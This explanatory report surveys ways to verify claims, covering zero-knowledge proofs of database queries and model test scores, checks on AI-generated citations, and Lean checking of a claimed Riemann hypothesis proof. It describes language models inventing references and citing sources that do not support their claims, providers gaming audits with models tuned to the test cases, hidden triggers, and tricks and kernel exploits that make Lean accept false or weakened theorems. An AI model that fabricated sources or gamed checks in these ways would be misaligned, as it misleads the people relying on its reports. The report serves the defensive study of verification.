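Gu and colleagues tested the system on TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, with a main table of 60,000 rows. One query that filters, groups and sorts the rows and computes eight totals and averages took 180 seconds to prove. The client checked the 8.6 KB proof in 0.6 seconds. Another query took 313 seconds to prove. Ordinary databases answer queries of this size almost instantly.

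The client can pass such a proof on to other people, who can check it themselves. ZKSQL, an earlier system by Li, Weng and colleagues, does not allow this because it proves an answer by exchanging messages with one particular client.

Proofs have become faster to produce since then. In *TruthTable*, Namboothiry, Shirzad and colleagues (2026) report that a proof for a million-row database takes an average of 55 seconds to produce and 32 milliseconds to check. Their system can prove 17 of the 22 TPC-H queries, the widest coverage they know of. In their abstract, they promise correct answers but do not mention keeping the data secret, so the two systems may not offer the same protection.

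Even a perfect proof reveals the answer to a query, and a client can combine answers to infer data the owner meant to keep private. A client who learns the average salary of ten employees, and then of nine of them, can work out the salary of the tenth. The owner therefore still has to decide which queries to accept. A hospital can also commit to false records and prove the answer to every query on them, so the proof depends entirely on the auditor to check that the records are accurate.

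### Matching quotations

To check a quotation, a program searches the source for the same string of characters. Some differences are harmless, such as curly quotation marks, line breaks and hyphens at the end of a line, so the program usually removes them from both texts first. Each further difference it ignores makes the check weaker. For instance, a program that ignored short words would accept a quotation with a missing "not".

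A model can also point to a passage instead of retyping it, so that software can copy the passage directly from the source. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Citations feature returns references to exact character positions in a source document.

A quotation can match its source exactly and still mislead. Suppose an economist writes, "It would be wrong to conclude that the rate cut caused the growth." A report that quotes the economist as writing "the rate cut caused the growth" passes an exact-match check, because those six words appear together in the source. Showing the whole source paragraph next to the quotation helps a reader catch the error, but only if they read the paragraph.

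Web pages also change. An analyst can save a copy of each page and publish its hash with the report, but the analyst could have edited the copy before hashing it. A copy made at the time by an independent archive is better evidence.

### Invented references

A program has to find the source of a quotation before it can match the text, and sometimes the source doesn't exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes a fabricated reference from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The reference credited "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article in a real journal and included a volume number, page numbers and a DOI, the permanent identifier of a scholarly work. Neither the article nor the DOI existed. Looking up the DOI would have exposed this reference, but a model can also attach a real DOI to an invented title, so the program has to compare the title and authors as well.

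In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to separate dead web links from invented ones. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the archive had no copy from any date. In the ten systems they tested, built on models from 2024 and 2025, 5 to 18 percent of links didn't work, and 3 to 13 percent of all links counted as invented. Rao and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, which is doubtful because a dead link to a real page also counts as invented if the archive never saved the page.

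The problem is largely fixable. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that performs this test and let them correct their own links. The share of broken links fell from 16 percent to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1 and to below 1 percent for the other two. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20 percent of links, often because websites blocked automated visits.

In scientific papers, invented references are rarer but increasing. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched large databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. A small share of titles had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team counted only the excess over that share since language models came into wide use. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 percent of references in bioRxiv, an archive of biology papers, and 1.91 percent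 in SSRN, which covers the social sciences. They estimate that papers from 2025 in the four archives they studied contain 146,932 invented references.

Other counts are much lower. A study in *The Lancet*, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found 4,046 fabricated references in about 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for a single month in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical articles. The totals depend on the method, but both studies found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* study, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

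A failed search doesn't prove that a reference was invented. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Arnold, Camp and colleagues (2026) began with 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education and confirmed only 30 as invented after checking by hand. Software can also miss invented references if it fails to extract them from a paper. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) describes a second audit of 50 survey papers about AI, which found 13 invented references in four of them. The first audit had extracted no references from three of those four.

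The databases are becoming less reliable. Once several papers cite the same invented work, Google Scholar may list it as an entry. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. Their method accepts a title if Google Scholar shows consistent citations to it in several papers, so it would also accept an invented reference that enough people copied.

### Whether the source supports the claim

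A working link to a real page on the right topic may still not support the sentence that cites it. Onweller and colleagues tested this with 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with links. A program extracted each cited sentence and downloaded the page, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Four of the results show the pattern:

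| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More searching made the reports less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who only clicked the links would not have noticed the decline.

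The figures for support are less certain than those for links. When the judge was unsure whether a sentence was supported, it counted the sentence as unsupported. The program also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the link may not have been meant to cover them all. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge by giving it the same evidence as their human annotators. It recognised 95 percent of the properly supported numbers, far more than their word-matching checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 numbers that belonged to something else. Among the numbers held back for testing, 52 passed both the model and the checker, and 51 of those were properly supported.

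Correctly confirming that a source supports a claim does not show that the source is reliable. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, no current benchmark covers every step from a claim's citation to the cited passage to the reliability of the source.

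## Proofs about a model's accuracy, and whether they hold on new data

A model that copies figures correctly 99 times out of 100 needs less checking than one that does so 80 times, so providers like to advertise high scores. If the weights are secret, customers can't repeat the test, but a zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed model got the advertised score. The proof doesn't show that the model will score as well on the customers' own cases.

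### Proving a test score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave an early demonstration that worked for many kinds of model. A provider with secret weights W proves its score on a public test set as follows:

1. The provider computes a hash of the weights, H(W), which serves as the commitment.
2. It runs the model on every test question and records the answers.
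3. For each question, it produces a proof that the weights behind H(W) give the recorded answer.
4. It publishes the answers and proofs. Anyone can check the proofs, compare the answers with the correct ones and work out the score.

Publishing every answer lets outsiders look for problems that the overall score doesn't show. For example, a face recognition system can have good average accuracy and still be much more accurate on white and male faces. But a competitor could use the published answers to train a copy of the model. To prevent this, the provider can add another proof that reveals only the final score.

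A customer who later doubts an answer can ask the provider for a proof that the model whose weights hash to H(W) produced it. If the provider can't supply one, it fails the challenge.

These proofs were slow in 2024. Proofs for an image classifier with 3,600 weights took 0.3 seconds per image, or 50 minutes for a test set of 10,000 images. Proofs for a language model with 250,000 weights, tiny by current standards, took 46 minutes per token. Even if each answer were a single token, proofs for a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions would have taken 32 days on one machine.

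*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports much shorter times for a text of 512 tokens: 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These figures add up the times for the main operations, measured or estimated on artificial data, so a complete proof may take longer. At 131 seconds per question, 10,000 questions would take one GPU 15 days.

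The same technique can prove other statistics, such as the demographic parity gap, a fairness measure that compares how often two groups get a favourable decision. If a model approves 60 percent of men's insurance claims and 55 percent of women's, the gap is the difference, 0.05.

### Passing an audit with a bad model

Luck and colleagues describe how such an audit can go wrong, using the insurance company from their earlier example. The company decides claims with a secret model and would save money by denying them. An auditor who wants to know whether the model is accurate sends the company a set of test cases. The company then commits to a model, proves that it scores well on those cases, and puts it into service.

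If the company knows the test cases before it commits to a model, it can prepare one for them. In one experiment, a model passed the audit with an accuracy above 99 percent but scored below 30 percent on fresh cases from the same distribution. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on these yes-or-no decisions. All the proofs would still be valid, and customers could confirm that the model in service was the one that had passed.

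Luck and colleagues tested accuracy audits on six standard datasets, covering subjects such as income, credit and crime. They held out 30 percent of each dataset to represent the cases a model would handle in use. Fairness audits, which they tested on three datasets, failed in the same way as the accuracy audits. The parity gap was close to 0 on the audit data but close to 1 on the held-out data, where one group nearly always got the favourable decision and the other almost never did. Someone who knew only part of the audit data could still mislead the auditor. Most of the experiments used decision trees, a simple type of model, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary.

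It would not help for the auditor to demand a proof that the company had followed an agreed training procedure, because the company would still choose the training data. Comparing the training data with the audit data statistically did not help either, because the standard tests that Luck and colleagues tried regularly found no difference.

Luck and colleagues found that six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable, though they found no fault with the cryptography in any of these schemes. Three of the six were vulnerable as described. The descriptions of the other three don't make clear when the provider sees the test data, but they suggest using public datasets, which a provider can study in advance.

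### From one dataset to a population

These schemes prove a statement about a particular dataset S, such as "the committed model is right on 99 percent of the cases in S". A customer is likely to read this as "the model is right on 99 percent of cases like mine", which is a statement about a population. The first statement can be true and the second false, just as a student who saw the exam questions the night before can answer them all correctly without knowing the subject well.

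Let ℓ_S be the share of cases in S that the model gets wrong, and ℓ the probability that it gets a new case from the population wrong. The usual soundness guarantee prevents a provider from lying about ℓ_S. Luck and colleagues propose a security definition that covers ℓ. If a provider commits to a model whose ℓ is above a stated limit, the auditor must reject it with high probability, whatever the provider does. The limit has to be somewhat higher than the advertised error rate, because a sample of limited size can't reliably distinguish an error rate of 1 percent from one of 1.01 percent.

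They also prove that a simple protocol, commit-sample-prove, meets this definition:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh cases at random from the population and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's error rate on those cases is below a threshold.

The vulnerable schemes use the same tools but let the provider see the test cases before committing to a model. A provider that commits first can't adapt the model to the cases, so they are a fair test.

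Liang and colleagues follow the same order for language models, but their auditor may pick the test texts in any way, and the proof covers only those texts. To draw a conclusion about a population of texts, the auditor would have to pick the test texts from it at random.

The auditor also can't reuse cases, because the provider sees them during the audit. Luck and colleagues list three ways around this: collecting fresh data for every audit, hiding the cases from the provider with further cryptography, or continually checking the model on real customers' cases. Running the test in an enclave can also hide the cases, if the hardware is trustworthy.

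Fresh test data doesn't solve the problem for every property. Differential privacy, for instance, limits how much any one person's record can influence a model. A provider can prove that it followed a training procedure designed to ensure this, but the guarantee depends on training data that the provider supplies. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider can undermine the guarantee without knowing any audit data, and they leave the remedy to future work.

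### How many fresh cases an audit needs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far a random sample is likely to mislead the auditor. For n independent cases, the probability that ℓ_S differs from ℓ by more than δ is at most

2e^(–2nδ²).

To measure accuracy to within two percentage points with 95 percent confidence, the auditor sets this expression equal to 0.05 and δ to 0.02:

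n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 4,612.

The number of cases needed doesn't depend on the size of the population, but halving the margin of error to one point quadruples it to about 18,400.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any level of accuracy, so it is conservative for models that are nearly always right. If the auditor draws only 530 cases and passes any model with at most nine errors, the binomial formula shows that a model with 99 percent accuracy will pass about 96 percent of the time, and one with 97 percent accuracy will pass less than 5 percent of the time. A much smaller audit would be unfair to honest providers. With 99 cases and no errors allowed, the 97 percent model would pass about 5 percent of audits, but the 99 percent model would pass only 37 percent.

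Luck and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases with δ = 0.02, which keeps the chance of either kind of mistake below one in a thousand. If the advertised error rate is t, their auditor accepts an error rate of up to t + δ in the sample and can then conclude that the true rate is at most t + 2δ. A model advertised as 99 percent accurate (t = 1 percent) can therefore pass with errors in 3 percent of the sample, and passing guarantees only 95 percent accuracy. A customer would learn more from the sample result itself. If the model made 100 errors in 10,000 cases, its true error rate is probably between 0.8 and 1.2 percent.

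A very low chance of passing a bad model is useful when the provider can repeat the audit. A bad model with a 5 percent chance of passing each audit has a 64 percent chance of passing at least one of twenty. If the chance per audit is 0.1 percent, the chance of passing at least one falls to 2 percent. Customers should still ask how many audits the provider went through.

Someone also has to establish the correct answer for every case. If an insurance expert needs ten minutes per claim, 4,612 claims take about 770 hours. Results for smaller groups are less precise. A group that makes up 5 percent of the population will have about 500 cases in a sample of 10,000, which gives a margin of error of six percentage points at 95 percent confidence.

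Even a large random sample represents only the population it came from. A model's accuracy on last year's insurance claims may be a poor guide to its accuracy on a new kind of policy. A sample can also miss rare failures. If a hidden trigger makes the model misbehave in one case in a million, a random sample of 10,000 cases has a 99 percent chance of including none of those failures.

In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) consider test accuracy unreliable, partly because of hidden triggers. They propose instead proving how much a model's error on its training data increases when its weights undergo a series of small changes. Models whose error increases less tend to do better on new data, and in their experiments this measure exposed some bad models that test accuracy had missed. A zero-knowledge proof of the measurement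 took 89 minutes for one image classifier, compared with an estimated 118,671 hours to prove its whole training run. However, the measure only correlates with performance on new data and doesn't guarantee it. The method also assumes that the provider can't forge or alter the training data, so it doesn't cover the kind of manipulation that Luck and colleagues studied.

### Hiding the test questions

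A provider that doesn't have to commit to a model can give the auditor better answers than it gives its customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta found out which search terms Japanese regulators were using to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches, and deleted what it found, so the regulators' searches made the platform look better than it was.

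Very few false answers may be needed. In an audit with 200 people from each of two groups, changing two answers reduces the parity gap by 0.01, which can be enough to pass. The auditor can include some questions whose real answers it already knows, perhaps because it asked them earlier through the provider's public service. But with 20 such questions among the 400, the chance of catching one of the two changes is only

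1 – (1 – 2/400)^20 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10 percent, even if the provider can't tell which questions they are.

Godinot and colleagues therefore hide the audit questions in a much larger set. The provider has to answer the whole set and can't change its answers afterward. The auditor then collects the ones it wants by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading entries in a database without revealing which ones. Because the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will collect, it has to falsify many more of them to be confident of passing, and the auditor is more likely to notice. The method adds little computation and requires no change to the model. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof about a committed model, it offers only a chance of catching false answers.

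### Checking a model with less data than it took to train

An audit can show that a model is wrong 15 percent of the time, but the customer may also want to know whether a better model is possible. If the data are noisy, 15 percent may be the lowest error rate anyone could achieve. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a customer can find out with less data than it would take to train a model from scratch. A proof that the provider carried out the training correctly doesn't show that the model is good, because correct training can produce a poor model, even from good data.

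In this setting, a prover offers a model and claims that no other model of the same type has a much lower error rate. The verifier can estimate the offered model's error rate from a modest random sample, but it is hard to show that none of the others does much better.

For example, suppose the models under consideration are rules that call a patient ill if a blood reading is above some cutoff. The prover identifies two groups, the 10 percent of patients who are ill with readings below 40 and the 10 percent who are healthy with readings above 60. A rule that gets anyone in the first group right must have a cutoff below 40, so it wrongly calls everyone in the second group ill. The two groups are therefore a certificate that every possible cutoff misjudges at least 10 percent of patients, and the verifier can check their sizes with a small sample. If the prover's rule is wrong 15 percent of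 the time, the verifier knows that no other cutoff could improve on it by more than five percentage points.

Now suppose there are d hospitals, each with its own cutoff. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for a fixed level of accuracy and confidence, learning good cutoffs takes a number of samples proportional to d, but a verifier with a prover's help needs only about √d. For 10,000 hospitals, that means on the order of 100 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Even if the prover is dishonest and has unlimited computing power, the theorem guarantees that, with high probability, any rule the verifier accepts has an error rate of at most twice the best possible one, plus a small margin.

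The saving is possible because the prover states how the errors are distributed among the hospitals, and the verifier tests whether its own sample fits that description instead of checking each hospital. The test can count repeats in the sample. Repeats begin to appear after about √d draws from d equally likely values, which is why two people in a group of 23 will probably share a birthday even though there are 365 days in a year. An unexpected number of repeats is evidence against the prover's description.

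The theorem assumes that the verifier draws its own independent samples from the same population as the prover. If the prover supplied the samples, it could choose ones that fit a false description.

The saving has limits. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a set of models for which verification takes as many samples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) summarises a later result by Saachi Mutreja and Shafer, which shows that every proof system of this kind needs at least on the order of √d/ε² samples. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit, and ε is the permitted margin of error. Large neural networks have very high VC dimensions, so even √d could be large.

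In another protocol from the 2020 paper, the prover can get the correct answer for any case it chooses, as a laboratory can by running an experiment, while the verifier has answers only for random cases. The verifier tells the prover which experiments to run and includes some whose results it already knows. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such protocols could make certain scientific studies cheaper to check. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds protocols for more types of function, and *Refereed Learning* (2025) considers how untrusted helpers could assist in judging a model when nobody knows how its developer trained it.

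### Verifying claims about a population

Many claims in data analysis describe a population without using a model. For example, a firm might report how many of the million products in an online catalogue people buy. This number is hard to estimate because a sample misses most of the rarely bought products. Estimating how many of N possible values occur takes on the order of N/log N samples, or about 72,000 for a million products, again leaving out constants.

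Herman and Rothblum (2022) proved in *Verifying The Unseen* that, with help from an untrusted prover, a verifier can check such a claim using about √N samples, which is on the order of 1,000 for the catalogue. The same holds for claims about how evenly the purchases are spread.

*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) extended this to almost any property that a computer could check efficiently given the full distribution, meaning the share of every value. The verifier needs about √N/ρ² samples to tell a distribution that has the property from one in which at least a fraction ρ of the purchases (a tenth, if ρ = 0.1) would have to be different for the property to hold. The protocol takes four messages. An honest prover needs roughly N samples, about as many as the analysis itself would take. The guarantee holds against provers with realistic computing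 power, provided that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

The protocol relies on a commitment. In a simpler version, the prover uses a Merkle tree to commit to a table listing each value's share of the distribution. The verifier uses its own samples to test whether the table is close to the real distribution, and can then look up the entries it needs. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that testing samples against a stated distribution is also closely related to verifying learned models.

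Both of Herman and Rothblum's results require the verifier to have its own samples, and the two write that without any access to the distribution, "verification is impossible". Researchers are therefore studying better kinds of access. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that can draw samples from a chosen part of the population, such as a single category in the catalogue.

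The 2025 protocol also doesn't produce a proof that other people can check. The verifier has to send some of its samples to the prover, so the Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces a verifier's random messages with hashes, doesn't apply. Whether a different version could avoid this is an open question. For now, a client relying on somebody else's verification has to trust that the verifier drew its samples from the population and didn't get them from the firm that made the claim.

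## Machine-checked mathematics: the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A mathematical theorem follows from definitions and axioms alone, so a complete proof settles it without the fresh samples needed for claims about a population, such as what people buy or how often a model is wrong. It is difficult to know that a proof is complete, and proof assistants are programs that check this. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

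Formal proofs used to be rare because people had to write them. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its AI had written the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, but no paper for referees to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, a referee would need almost 14 years to read that many. The people who maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof as correct the day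 after its release.

### How Lean checks a proof

The simplest theorems fit on one line, like this one from LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*:

theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl

The theorem's name is "one_plus_one", its statement is "1 + 1 = 2", and its proof is "rfl", which proves an equation when both sides compute to the same value. Lean builds the natural numbers from zero by repeatedly taking the next number, so 2 is the number after 1. It defines addition by two rules: n + 0 is n, and n plus the number after m is the number after n + m. By the second rule, 1 + 1 is the number after 1 + 0. By the first rule, 1 + 0 is 1, so 1 + 1 is the number after 1, which is 2.

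A small program called the kernel (unrelated to the kernels of operating systems or graphics chips) carries out this check. The kernel treats every proof as an object called a proof term, and every statement as a description of the objects that count as its proofs. A proof that "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose f proves that every number divisible by 4 is even, and p proves that 12 is divisible by 4. Then f applied to 12 and p is a proof that 12 is even. If someone applies f to 14 and a proof that 14 is divisible by 7, the kernel rejects the step because f requires a proof that 14 is divisible by 4.

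People write short commands called tactics instead of writing millions of such steps by hand. Tactics are programs that search for a proof term. The kernel checks every term a tactic produces, so a bug in the tactic doesn't endanger the result. The same check catches errors in proofs written by a language model.

Proofs can also cite earlier theorems. Hales reports that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Proofs ultimately depend on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and one lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal. Authors can add their own axioms or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends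 on.

### The hypothesis as Lean states it

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, formulated in 1859, concerns its zeros, the complex numbers at which the function equals zero. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion. If the hypothesis is true, a 1976 result by Lowell Schoenfeld guarantees that the standard estimate of this count is off by at most about 1.1 million.

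Mathlib's version of the hypothesis says that for every complex number s, if

- zeta of s is 0,
- s is not –2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and
- s is not 1,

then the real part of s is 1/2.

The second condition excludes the zeros at –2, –4, –6 and so on, which mathematicians have long understood. The third excludes 1, where the zeta function has no finite value. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one at that point, and the third condition keeps this made-up value from affecting the definition.

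In Lean, division of natural numbers drops the remainder, so 1/2 is 0. In this definition, Lean treats 1/2 as a real number because the real part of s is a real number. With natural-number division, the statement would wrongly put the zeros on the line where the real part of s is 0.

The project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) added this statement to Mathlib more than a year before Alpöge's release, so neither he nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem about primes in evenly spaced sequences, which would have been hard to do with a badly wrong definition.

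*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by pengowray, maps the 175,187 files, called modules, in Alpöge's proof and shows that two of them contain the whole claim, so a reader can learn what was proved without reading the others. One defines four propositions in addition to Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, including a version of the hypothesis for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The other proves all five by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 modules.

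### What the checkers did

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The certificate of correctness, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers them in turn:

1. *Does the formal statement match the informal one?* It is Mathlib's own, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
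2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got identical copies of the raw proof.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared it with Alpöge's theorem and found them the same.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's official kernel and several independent kernels accepted it.

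Code of this size is hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the checks Sutherland ran on the day of the release. He compiled the code and confirmed that his 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, since "riemannZeta" could have meant some other function in an altered copy. He then exported the proof as a data file of about 62 gigabytes and checked it with independent kernels. One of them, con-leche, accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, whereas Alpöge had spent months working on the proof with Claude.

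The log also records checks that stopped without finding an error in the proof. The lean4lean kernel reached its step limit on five modules, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche declined the proof because it did not support one of the data types used, which the newer version handled.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems, about 220 times shorter, and Rubinstein checked that too. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these results:

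| Check | Problem it would expose | 17 million lines | 76,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compile | Missing or broken code | 175,187 modules, no errors | 794 modules, no errors |
| List of axioms | Assumptions the author added | Three standard axioms only | Three standard axioms only |
| Replay through Lean's kernel | Theorems slipped in without a check | All modules accepted | All modules accepted |
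| Other kernels | A bug in Lean's kernel | One, nanoda, accepted | Five accepted |
| Comparison of statements | A proof of some other theorem | Rubinstein explains the match in words | A program confirmed the match |

Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks. Readers need not trust Claude to judge its own work, because the kernels are ordinary programs and both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the checks. Sutherland's page includes the exported proof and its hash, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the file, confirm that it is the one he tested and run a kernel on it without compiling anything.

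These checks don't explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein is writing a guide with the help of three AI systems. Its second version has 265 pages and still rests on thirteen statements it does not prove outright. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together*, by Bartosz Naskręcki (writing as nasqret, 2026), divides the argument into one hard estimate about primes and two well-understood steps that turn that estimate into a statement about zeros.

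### Statements that mean something else

Suppose an AI system reports a proof that a firm's income minus its spending is never negative, and supplies this theorem: for all natural numbers a and b, a − b is at least 0. Lean accepts it because the natural numbers have no negatives and Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The theorem is correct, but it holds even for a firm that spends more than it earns. Lean also defines division by zero as 0, so the average of an empty table of growth rates is 0/0 = 0. These conventions are convenient for mathematicians, but a reader has to know about them to understand what a theorem shows.

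Buzzard gives an example of the opposite mistake, a statement that is too strong. He writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement compiles, but it is false, so no proof of it will compile. People tend to find mistakes of this kind when they can't complete the proof, but they can miss mistakes that make a statement too weak.

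In October 2026, the company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Mathlib lacked many of the definitions needed to state the theorem, so the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. A definition that accidentally left out a group would probably have made the theorem false and blocked the proof. But a definition loose enough to admit extra groups could make the theorem easier to prove, so experts still need to read the definitions.

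Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's headline result. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October, and Buzzard estimates that for 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the full conjecture, though a hurried reader could easily assume it did.

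A theorem's statement can also include assumptions. If it begins "suppose 0 = 1", any conclusion follows, yet the list of axioms looks normal. Rute (2025) warned of inconsistent assumptions placed before a theorem, but added that such tricks had been rare. Honest authors often use explicit assumptions too. Naskręcki, for instance, separately checked that the hard estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, but that implication alone does not prove the hypothesis.

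In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny files to compare these defences. All seven compile, and five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms exposed two flawed files, and replaying the proof through the kernel exposed a third. The other three flawed files passed every automated check because their definitions changed what the statement meant, and only reading those definitions revealed the problem.

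### Comparator

A Lean file can run programs while it compiles, so a dishonest author could also use one to delete the reader's files or alter the statement the reader means to check the proof against. Lean's *Comparator* is a tool for judging proofs from untrusted people or AI systems.

The reader writes a "challenge" file with the theorem's statement and "sorry" in place of a proof. The other party supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator then does the following:

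1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can change on the computer.
2. It exports both results as plain data that can't run anything.
3. It checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the reader has permitted.
5. It sends the exported solution through the kernel.

Nobody had written down the intended statement separately in Sonny's seven files. With a trusted challenge file, step 3 would catch a solution that redefined "2 + 2" or added an assumption. Comparator can't help if the challenge file is wrong. If that file stated the theorem about bankrupt firms, Comparator would confirm a proof of that theorem. Lean's official guidance calls Comparator the gold standard and recommends it for high-risk cases such as prize competitions.

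When a question leaves part of the statement for the solver to fill in, a human also needs to judge the answer. Suppose a challenge asks for a proposition X and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when X is, in the hope that X will be "true" or "false". A solver can set X to be the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator accepts this answer, even though it doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true.

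Rubinstein ran the current version of Comparator on the short proof with all the kernels that come with Lean, which took five hours. He ran it without the sandbox, which Waterloo's computers do not allow. Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

### Bugs in the kernels

A kernel with a bug might accept a proof of a false statement, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people had found very few such bugs in Lean until AI models became good at finding them in 2026.

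In January, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) showed how to give Lean's kernel a "natural number" with a negative value. Lean then concluded that this number was neither greater than 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor less than or equal to it. Hanson used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

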